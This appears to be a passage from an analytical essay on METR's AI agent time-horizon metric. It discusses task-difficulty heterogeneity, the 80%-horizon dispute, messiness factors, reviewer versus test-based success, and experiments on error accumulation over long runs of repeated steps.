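Differences between tasks offer another explanation for the falling hazard in the Weibull fits of Hamilton (2026). Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, as Ord originally proposed, but higher on some tasks than on others. In the table below, half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 36 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours.

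| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 71% | 84% | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 89% | 13% | 51% | 0.06 |
| 12 hours | 79% | 2% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 24 hours | 63% | 0.02% | 32% | 0.02 |

The average roughly follows the invented agent's success curve. The hazard of the average curve, called the pooled hazard, falls by a factor of eight between one hour and 24 hours, although the hazard of each kind of task stays constant. By 12 hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so any further drop in success comes almost entirely from the easy ones, where the risk per hour is low.

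A group's average risk can fall over time even when no member's risk changes, which is a familiar problem in the study of populations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This pattern would appear even if each person's risk stayed constant, as long as some people had a higher risk than others, because those at high risk would reoffend early and drop out of the group. In the paper's illustration, 80% of a group has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest has a hazard of 0.01, so the group's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01.

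With a continuous range of hazards, the average can match METR's logistic curve exactly. Let λ be the agent's hazard on a particular task, so that its chance of success is e^(−λt). Suppose that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, which makes low hazards common and high ones increasingly rare. The average success rate at length t is then

p(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

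where the integral runs over all hazards from zero to infinity. This is the logistic curve with a slope of 1. Its hazard is 1/(h + t), which falls at every length. With a 6-hour horizon, the hazard is one sixth per hour on the shortest tasks, half that at 6 hours and a quarter of it at 18 hours.

This requires a wide but believable spread of half-lives. The median half-life would be 6 hours, and the middle 80% of tasks would range from 1.8 to 39 hours. A slope below 1, such as the invented agent's 0.77, requires hazards that vary even more.

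Ord worked out a similar case in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), two years before applying survival analysis to AI agents. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last longer. If constant hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance of surviving to a late time t is roughly proportional to 1/t, as on a logistic curve with a slope of 1. The pooled hazard can eventually fall even if every individual hazard rises as a power of time. An agent that grew more error-prone during every run could therefore still appear to have a falling hazard.

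The effect lasts only if some hazards are arbitrarily close to zero. If every task carries even a small minimum risk per hour, the average curve eventually becomes exponential. This happens in the table, where the pooled hazard levels off at the hazard of the easy tasks, about 0.02 per hour. An evaluator would need tasks much longer than an agent's 50% horizon to detect such a minimum.

Average success rates alone cannot show whether the hazard declines within each task or only across tasks, but repeated runs provide some evidence. If hazards followed the exponential distribution above, success rates on tasks of length h would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and six runs would all succeed or all fail on 29% of the tasks. GPT-5's runs did so on about two thirds of tasks near its horizon. The differences between tasks must therefore be larger than the derivation assumes.

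The large number of tasks that an agent either always passes or always fails also suggests that failures come more from missing skills or knowledge than from random slips that accumulate over time. But repeated runs can't establish whether the hazard within a single task is constant, rising or falling unless we know when each failure happened.

### Whether a fresh agent starts at a disadvantage

The distinction matters when deciding whether to divide a long job among several agents. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combined the half-life curve with the price of running AI models to estimate when agents are worth using. An update the next day added a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7 and concluded that dividing a long plan among fresh agents is actively harmful.

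On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If ten agents take 16 hours of the plan each, each has a 69% chance of success, and the chance that all ten succeed is under 3%. According to the update, splitting the plan lowers the chance of success because each new agent starts at the high failure rate found early in a task, while a single agent would already be past that stage.

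That is only true if the hazard falls during a run. If each plan has its own constant hazard, ten agents working in turn face the same total risk as one agent working alone. The calculation is wrong because 69% is an average over easy and hard tasks, while the pieces of one plan are probably similar in difficulty. Suppose easy and hard plans are equally common, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each piece of an easy plan and a 45% chance of completing each piece of a hard one. With ten pieces per plan, the agents would complete 60% of the easy plans and almost none of the hard ones, or 30% overall. Multiplying the average chance per piece, 70%, by itself over ten pieces would give only 3%.

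Alternatively, the ten pieces might have nothing in common, so that each is like a new task drawn at random. Then 3% is about right for ten agents, but 16% is too high for a single agent, which has to complete the same ten pieces and would do no better. In either case, changing agents does not by itself lower the success rate.

Handing over work can have other effects. A new agent may not know what the last one learned, which would hurt. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that accuracy per step declined over long runs, so a fresh start might help. An evaluator would have to test handovers directly, because a curve of average success against human time doesn't show their effects.

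If the agent with a slope of 1 and a 6-hour horizon has worked on a longer task for six hours without a fatal error, its expected hazard for the next hour has halved, from one sixth to one twelfth. If the hazard on each task is constant, the estimate falls because we have learned that this is probably one of the easier tasks, not because the agent has become more reliable. A fresh agent that took over the task at that point would face the same lower risk. Ord makes the same point about a radioactive material with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom lasts, the more stable we should think the material is, even though the material hasn't changed.

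### Estimating each task's difficulty

METR's standard fit measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes humans. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published a fit that also gives each task a latent difficulty, inferred from which agents solve it. For an agent with ability α and a task with difficulty θ, the log odds of success are α − βθ, with the same slope β for all agents.

A task's latent difficulty has three parts: the average difficulty of tasks that take humans the same time, an adjustment for the task's family, and an adjustment for the task itself. The average comes from a spline shared by all agents. A ten-minute task that strong agents keep failing gets a high difficulty despite its length. The fitting procedure estimates task difficulties and agent abilities, refits the spline to those difficulties, and repeats.

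Another parameter allows for repeated runs of an agent on the same task agreeing more than ability and difficulty can explain. For example, an agent might know an obscure software library that one task needs and pass that task every time, while equally capable agents fail it. The fit treats repeated runs as partly redundant, so an agent–task pair with many runs does not get too much weight.

Nguyen and Fithian compute an agent's success curve by averaging its predicted success over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length can have. They also tried a simpler fit that keeps the shared spline but has no latent difficulties.

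To test both fits on held-out tasks, they divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They measured the errors with four scoring rules under three ways of weighting the tasks, and both fits did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. The improvement was largest for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual agents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from combining results across agents.

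Earlier spline fits at METR did not beat the shared-slope fit. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because each agent had its own spline. A flexible curve fitted only to one agent's noisy results follows much of the noise. Sharing the spline lets the results of all 26 agents determine its shape.

### What a tenfold rise in horizon means

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks in the flat range still differ considerably in difficulty, but the time they take humans is a poor predictor of which ones are hard.

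Nguyen and Fithian compare an agent with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon, which is almost two doublings ahead on METR's chart. Yet at every task length they plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, the two agents' success rates differ much less than those of other agents on the chart whose horizons differ by a similar ratio.

METR's chart still seems to be a good record of how capable agents have become at these tasks, even where its figure in minutes is not the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each agent's ability α, which does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The straight-line fit uses results from tasks of every length, so one flat stretch barely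 changes its estimate of ability.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent the work people care about, that one difficulty number per task is enough for all agents, and that the human times are accurate. The last assumption is doubtful because METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. If the expert guesses 20 minutes for a task that takes two hours, the fit will treat it as an unusually difficult 20-minute task. Real differences between tasks, such as how messy they are, also add to the spread in difficulty at a given length, and the fit cannot separate them from these errors.

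### The dispute over 80% horizons

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affects what an 80% horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss reanalyzed METR's results with a Bayesian model that, like Nguyen and Fithian's, gives each task its own difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

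Moss distinguished two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from those of that length. At 50% the two horizons are the same, because easier tasks raise the average success rate as much as harder ones lower it. At 80% the agent has at most 20 percentage points to gain on an easier task but up to 80 to lose on a harder one, so the marginal horizon is shorter.

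For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR reported 15 minutes, which Moss interpreted as roughly the typical horizon. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters for predicting success on a new task.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates the average difficulty of one-hour tasks, so it cannot report a typical horizon. Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one and added that the spread in difficulty should already be part of the curve's shape.

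Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical, but did not fully accept that they were marginal. Moss objected that a marginal horizon requires averaging over the differences between tasks, which METR's method never explicitly does.

Kwa and Barry have the better argument. In the table of easy and hard tasks, an evaluator who knew nothing about the two groups could find the average success rate at each length by counting passes. The explicit averaging is necessary only if the fit first separates the tasks by difficulty. METR's estimate can still be wrong for a separate reason, which is that the logistic curve may have the wrong shape.

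The size of Moss's correction is also doubtful. A marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a fifth of tasks that take a person 48 seconds, and a larger share of longer tasks. But METR had reported that agents from early 2025 passed almost all tasks under four minutes.

A spread of 4.7 is also not enough to produce a tenfold gap by itself. If the invented agent's tasks varied in difficulty by that much, its marginal 80% horizon of 1 hour would correspond to a typical 80% horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes. Moss's fit also allows tasks to differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

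Barry had built a similar Bayesian fit and found marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. When calculating horizons, Barry excluded tasks whose human times were only estimates, and suspected that Moss had overestimated the spread by including them. Errors in those times look like differences in difficulty, so they pull the marginal horizon down.

Kwa expected the correct marginal figure to be longer than METR's, because removing errors from the human times would make the curve steeper. For the latest agent in Moss's original analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes and his typical horizon was 110 minutes. A month later, Barry estimated in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting for errors in human times would raise 80%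 horizons by perhaps 20%, with anything from zero to 50% plausible.

Moss argued that the short marginal horizons are correct if METR's human times are exact, but agreed that a proper estimate would have to allow for errors in those times. Because only one time per task was published, Moss thought such an estimate would depend heavily on its assumptions, and that 80% horizons in general already did.

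Even a tenfold error would shift every agent's 80% horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. At the 4.3-month doubling time Moss estimated, it would move forecast dates by only about 14 months.

The choice of growth trend made a similar difference. Moss found that exponential growth and three other trends fitted past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. With exponential growth, agents would reach a one-month 50% horizon in September 2028 on average, and with an accelerating trend they would reach it in November 2027. Progress since then has been faster than either trend, and at the late-2026 pace agents would reach that horizon around the middle of 2027.

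## Whether length itself or messiness causes the decline

Tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder in other ways. A ten-minute coding task usually comes with an exact description of what the program should do, while a week-long project often has a partly open goal, draws on several kinds of expertise, and requires someone to judge when the work is good enough. If these difficulties cause agents to fail, success rates will fall as human completion time rises, even if length itself does no harm.

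Suppose every task is either clear or vague, and an agent passes 95% of clear tasks and 5% of vague ones, whatever their length. Suppose also that longer tasks are more often vague. With 60 tasks at each length, the results could look like this:

| Human time | Clear tasks | Vague tasks | Expected passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 10 | 48 | 80% |
| 6 hours | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
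| 36 hours | 10 | 50 | 12 | 20% |

These rates match the invented agent's exactly, even though length has no effect on either kind of task. The cause matters to anyone who uses the agent, because cutting a vague 36-hour job into one-hour pieces would not help if the pieces were just as vague. Rewriting the instructions clearly would raise the chance of success from 5% to 95%.

METR's task collection similarly mixes length with other traits. Its three task sets differ in kind as well as length, from single-step questions in SWAA to open-ended research problems in RE-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly all SWAA questions, 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, which their smooth curve does not capture.

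The pass mark changes too. On RE-Bench, it comes from people who were trying to get the best score they could and had AI tools available. Longer tasks also tend to have continuous scores, so pass-or-fail marking lowers agents' results more on those tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think the higher figure overstates its ability, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

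### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work is often less orderly than their tasks. No task involves coordinating with other autonomous agents. Few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts. To test whether such differences matter, they defined 16 "messiness" factors, which fall roughly into four groups.

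| Concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | Real-life source; scoring that is not purely automatic; scoring rules left partly unstated; a need to satisfy the purpose of the task as well as its wording; no means of checking the answer along the way |
| Cost of mistakes | Limited resources; difficulty of returning to the starting state; likelihood of irreversible mistakes |
| Surroundings | A changing environment; difficulty of telling what caused an effect; opponents that exploit weaknesses; real-time coordination |
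| Demands on the agent | Seeking out information; a novel situation; modifying itself or its tools; improving its own general performance |

Some of the definitions are specific. For example, a task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner (20th percentile) would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work.

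Two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness. A task's score is the number of messiness factors it has. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST, each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Lengthening a task from six hours to nine would lower the invented agent's success rate by about the same amount, from 50% to about 42%.

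The estimated effect of messiness could be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues had already seen where AI models struggled when they chose factors they expected to cause trouble, so they may have overstated how much messiness matters in general. But they also compared messiness with the errors of a curve that already predicted success from length. Because messier tasks tend to be longer, that curve had already captured part of the effect of messiness. In a simple linear fit, if the correlation between messiness and log length were 0.5, this procedure would recover only three quarters of the true effect.

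To explain the decline, we would need to know how steeply success would fall with length if all tasks were equally messy. Kwa and colleagues give no figure for this. The invented agent's success rate drops from 99% on one-minute tasks to 45% on eight-hour tasks, a fall of 54 percentage points. If the average messiness score rose by four over that range, messiness would account for about 32 of those points. The rise of four is a guess, but the example shows that messiness, with an effect of the measured size, could explain much of the decline.

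When one AI model does better on a task than the task's length predicts, other models tend to as well, with an average correlation of 0.38. Messiness may be one of the factors, besides length, that make the same tasks hard for different models.

Kwa and colleagues then asked whether AI models were improving more slowly on messy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner groups. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

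This is somewhat reassuring about the trend, but equal percentage-point gains don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Rising from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while rising from 30% to 70% multiplies them by a little over five. Even the messier group was tidy compared with a research project, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that would score 12 or 15.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

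Software tests can check whether code works, but not whether a project's maintainers would want to keep it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. METR hoped to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in a separate METR trial, even though many of the trial's tasks took about an hour and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about that length.

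The 18 tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests that accompanied the human solutions. METR ran those tests on the agent's code, then separately judged whether the project could merge the code (accept it into the main version) without substantial further work. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

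The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the original tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took.

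Those repair times are rough because the people who estimated them were not the maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning. Still, the result suggests that an agent can pass without finishing the task, even if it saves two thirds of the labour and may therefore be useful.

A larger follow-up by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

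METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much reviewers' decisions vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Reviewers objected to code quality, but also to changes that broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

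The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, unlike human developers, who normally can. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents cannot produce acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

A stricter standard for success can eliminate an agent's 50% horizon without changing how task length affects the agent. Suppose reviewers accept half of the invented agent's passing work at every length. Its success rate is then 40% on one-hour tasks, 25% on six-hour tasks and 10% on 36-hour tasks. Success falls in the same proportions as before, but the agent no longer has a 50% horizon because it succeeds on just under 50% of even one-minute tasks.

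If reviewers rejected a larger share of long work, the curve would also become steeper. The two studies provide weak evidence that they do. In the 2025 study, where the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, METR rejected all four passing AI solutions. In the follow-up, where the human solutions averaged about 17 lines, maintainers would have accepted about half after adjustment. But the studies used different AI models and reviewers, and METR warns against comparing them strictly. Also, even if the true acceptance rate were one half, all four solutions would be rejected one time in 16.

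It is also uncertain whether merge rates are improving more slowly than automatic scores. METR estimated that they rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, moved further from tasks that a program can score. It included work that depends on judgment and matters for automating AI research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

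Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough to use. The change in rating suggests that agents are improving at this kind of work.

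One possible explanation for why agents lag on messy tasks is how they are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can quickly check for success, as in coding and mathematics. It works less well for tasks like choosing a new research direction, where nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good.

Kwa and colleagues also found that two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to guess a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly. More generally, agents had trouble telling whether their answers were right when they lacked tests or other easy checks. They often failed to look for information, too. In one task, they guessed how to use a programming interface and read the manual only after an error.

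METR has since built tasks around these weaknesses. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). An agent on a tight budget has to decide which experiments are worth running instead of trying everything. The evaluation also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

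Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes, so length is probably not why models do worse than people at it. This is evidence that judgment can be a problem even on short tasks. Designing an evaluation takes much longer and requires judgment throughout, so models could fail at it because of the length or the judgment. To measure the effect of length, METR would need tasks that require the same sort of judgment but take people different amounts of time.

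Even then, scoring would be difficult. People disagree about philosophical arguments, and whether an evaluation is useful may depend on what METR already has. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The critics' case and METR's reply

The newsletter Understanding AI objects that METR, like most benchmark developers, uses well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, unlike much of what people do at work. If so, METR's curve may overstate success on real work at every length. It may also fall too slowly, because messiness probably rises faster with length in real work than in METR's tasks. METR can build a week-long task with clear instructions and no colleagues, but few week-long jobs are like that.

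Naam found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured internally, and argues that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection.

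In its note on misreadings of time horizons, METR concedes that its tasks differ from real work in having clear goals, little messiness and little need for background knowledge, among other ways. It adds that AI companies can train models on any task a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' training environments, which is hard.

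Even very short jobs can be difficult when they require background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real changes to METR's own software, one job was to write simple comments across ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Agents failed to complete it in about 30 runs. Their knowledge of the relevant tools was good, often better than the contractors', but they handled the wider context of the code poorly.

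METR mainly defends the growth rate, since a constant gap would only delay each milestone. Using o1's horizon and the growth rate at the time, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizon would delay reaching a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. At the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, even a constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by only about a year and a half.

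That defence fails if the gap keeps widening. Naam's figures suggest that it does, but they cover only four months and compare internal measurements with horizons converted from benchmark scores. METR found similar progress on its messier and less messy tasks, though neither group was very messy. The critics' claim about the level of real-world performance is well supported, but the evidence that it is growing more slowly is much weaker so far.

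### Separating length from messiness

No statistical method can reliably separate the effects of length and messiness when the two nearly always occur together. METR's collection has very few short tasks with high messiness, so the most direct remedy is to build some, along with long tasks that have clear goals and good feedback. An evaluator could then vary length while holding messiness constant, and vice versa.

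In the example of clear and vague tasks, the agent passes 95% of clear tasks, whether they take one hour or six. If length were the whole cause, its success on clear tasks would drop from 80% at one hour to 50% at six. An evaluator would need about 36 clear tasks at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running the agent more often on fewer tasks would be a poor substitute, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

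Another approach is to change one feature of an existing task. Kwa and colleagues did this with an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%.

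The original instructions called the document the "AR report", but its name was the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the name, it searched more widely. The experiment had only about a hundred runs, and if they were split evenly between the versions, chance could explain a difference of this size. Still, it shows why evaluators can't assume that whatever slows people down also makes a task harder for agents. They also have to time people again after each change, because making a task messier can make it longer.

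Evaluators could also have both reviewers and automatic tests score the same work on tasks of widely varying length. If reviewers accepted the same share of test-passing work at every length, unmet quality standards would lower success rates by the same proportion throughout. If that share fell as tasks got longer, the automatic tests would be understating the decline. Reviewers would still have to record whether work on long tasks failed because of the length or because the goals were less clear.

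The most direct way to test the effect of length is to have the agent perform more of the same steps while holding the goal, the required expertise and the feedback constant.

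## What happens when a task is lengthened but its steps stay the same

The simplest test of length has an AI model repeat one operation many times. If the hundredth step is no harder than the first, any rise in the failure rate between them has to come from length. Researchers can check every step, so they can measure the hazard directly instead of inferring it by comparing different tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on keeping a running sum. The model first received a dictionary that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word and had to look up the word's number, add it to the total and report the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

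Most long tasks require knowledge and planning as well as execution. Here the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though each family had only three or four sizes.

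The models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### How falling accuracy shortens a run

The half-lives of 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9% assume that accuracy stays constant. If accuracy instead drops by 0.01 percentage points with every step, a model that starts at 99% falls to 98% after 100 steps.

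| Accuracy on the first step | Steps at 50% success, constant accuracy | Steps at 50% success, falling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 108 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 117 |

The decline shortens the first model's range by about a fifth and the third model's by 98%. Adding up the error rates shows why. After n steps, the 99.9% model has accumulated a risk of about 0.001n from its initial error rate and 0.00005n² from the decline. Its success rate falls to 50% when these sum to ln 2, or 0.693. This happens at about 108 steps, where the initial error rate contributes only 0.108 of the total.

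Halving the error rate doubles the horizon only if the rate is constant from step to step. If nearly all the risk comes from a steady decline in accuracy, halving the error rate at every step lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.4. A very accurate model would gain far more from a slower decline than from higher accuracy on the first step.

### The effect of a model's own errors

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any remaining decline had to come from the conversation's length.

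Both explanations were partly right. When the history was entirely correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. But even the large models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

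Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped with the running sum, but this does not work for a task that depends on something from much earlier.

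Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one response. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 at a success rate of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If GPT-5's accuracy was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps.

Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after the first one, so it cannot explain the first error. If a single error ruins the task, how success declines with length depends on accuracy after a correct history, which stayed almost constant over 100 turns for the largest models. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still recover from an error.

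An error can also persist because the model keeps building on it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number a long series of records. When Serval changed one of the model's numbers to be 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval added a reminder of the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

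Correcting the conversation in a running-sum task also corrects the total, but an agent's mistakes can remain in files and databases after they are removed from its history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 unfinished runs in which another model had entered a wrong value. With a truthful note about the error, the two models got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful content. Rewriting the history as if the correct value had been entered lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value itself had not been changed.

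According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of runs that contained one. Software engineering agents often recovered anyway because feedback from their environment exposed the problem. Computer-use agents more often noticed the error but stayed stuck.

### Other experiments with repeated steps

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. The models shifted every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Success stayed high on short strings and then dropped faster than a constant error rate would predict, in all 19 combinations of model and task.

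A Weibull curve fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. The range of lengths over which success fell from 80% to 20% implies a shape parameter, κ, of roughly 1.25 to 3. A κ above 1 means that the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step after succeeding so far, rises with length. METR's tasks gave values below 1, which imply a falling hazard.

However, Hou and colleagues compared strings of different lengths, not positions within a string, so a model might make more errors from the first letter of a long string rather than getting worse as it goes. In either case, splitting the string into shorter pieces should help, whereas it would make no difference if the error rate were constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length on the symbol task rose from about 80 symbols to 136 when it split the string in two, and to 155 when it split it in three.

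By contrast, *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used three types of puzzle, with 5 to 50 steps, and found that a constant accuracy per step accounted for more than 90% of the variation in success on two of them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to track seven changing variables, its success rate fell from 98% at 5 steps to 55% at 50. A constant accuracy of 98.7% per step predicts 94% and 52%.

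The fit is less convincing for the other type of puzzle, in which the model rearranged a small grid. Claude's fitted per-step accuracy of 92.9% predicts 69% success at 5 steps and 2.5% at 50, but the actual rates were 58% and 10%. Success fell more slowly than it would if the chance of failure were the same at every step. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, since about a fifth of Claude's correct answers on this puzzle followed incorrect intermediate steps.

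Serval provides the clearest error rates by step position, though only for the small Qwen3-8B. For each of 400 records, the model had to give the record's number, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the integers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, with no clear rise. The chance of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

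At an error rate of 0.19% per step, half of the runs would get through about 365 steps without a recognition error. With the jump in the error rate at step 200, the figure is about 228. But the later steps, though they looked the same, were harder because they depended on a longer history. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the run. When codes were repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more of them in the second half than in the first. It also wrongly reported new codes as repeats more often once it had seen many codes.

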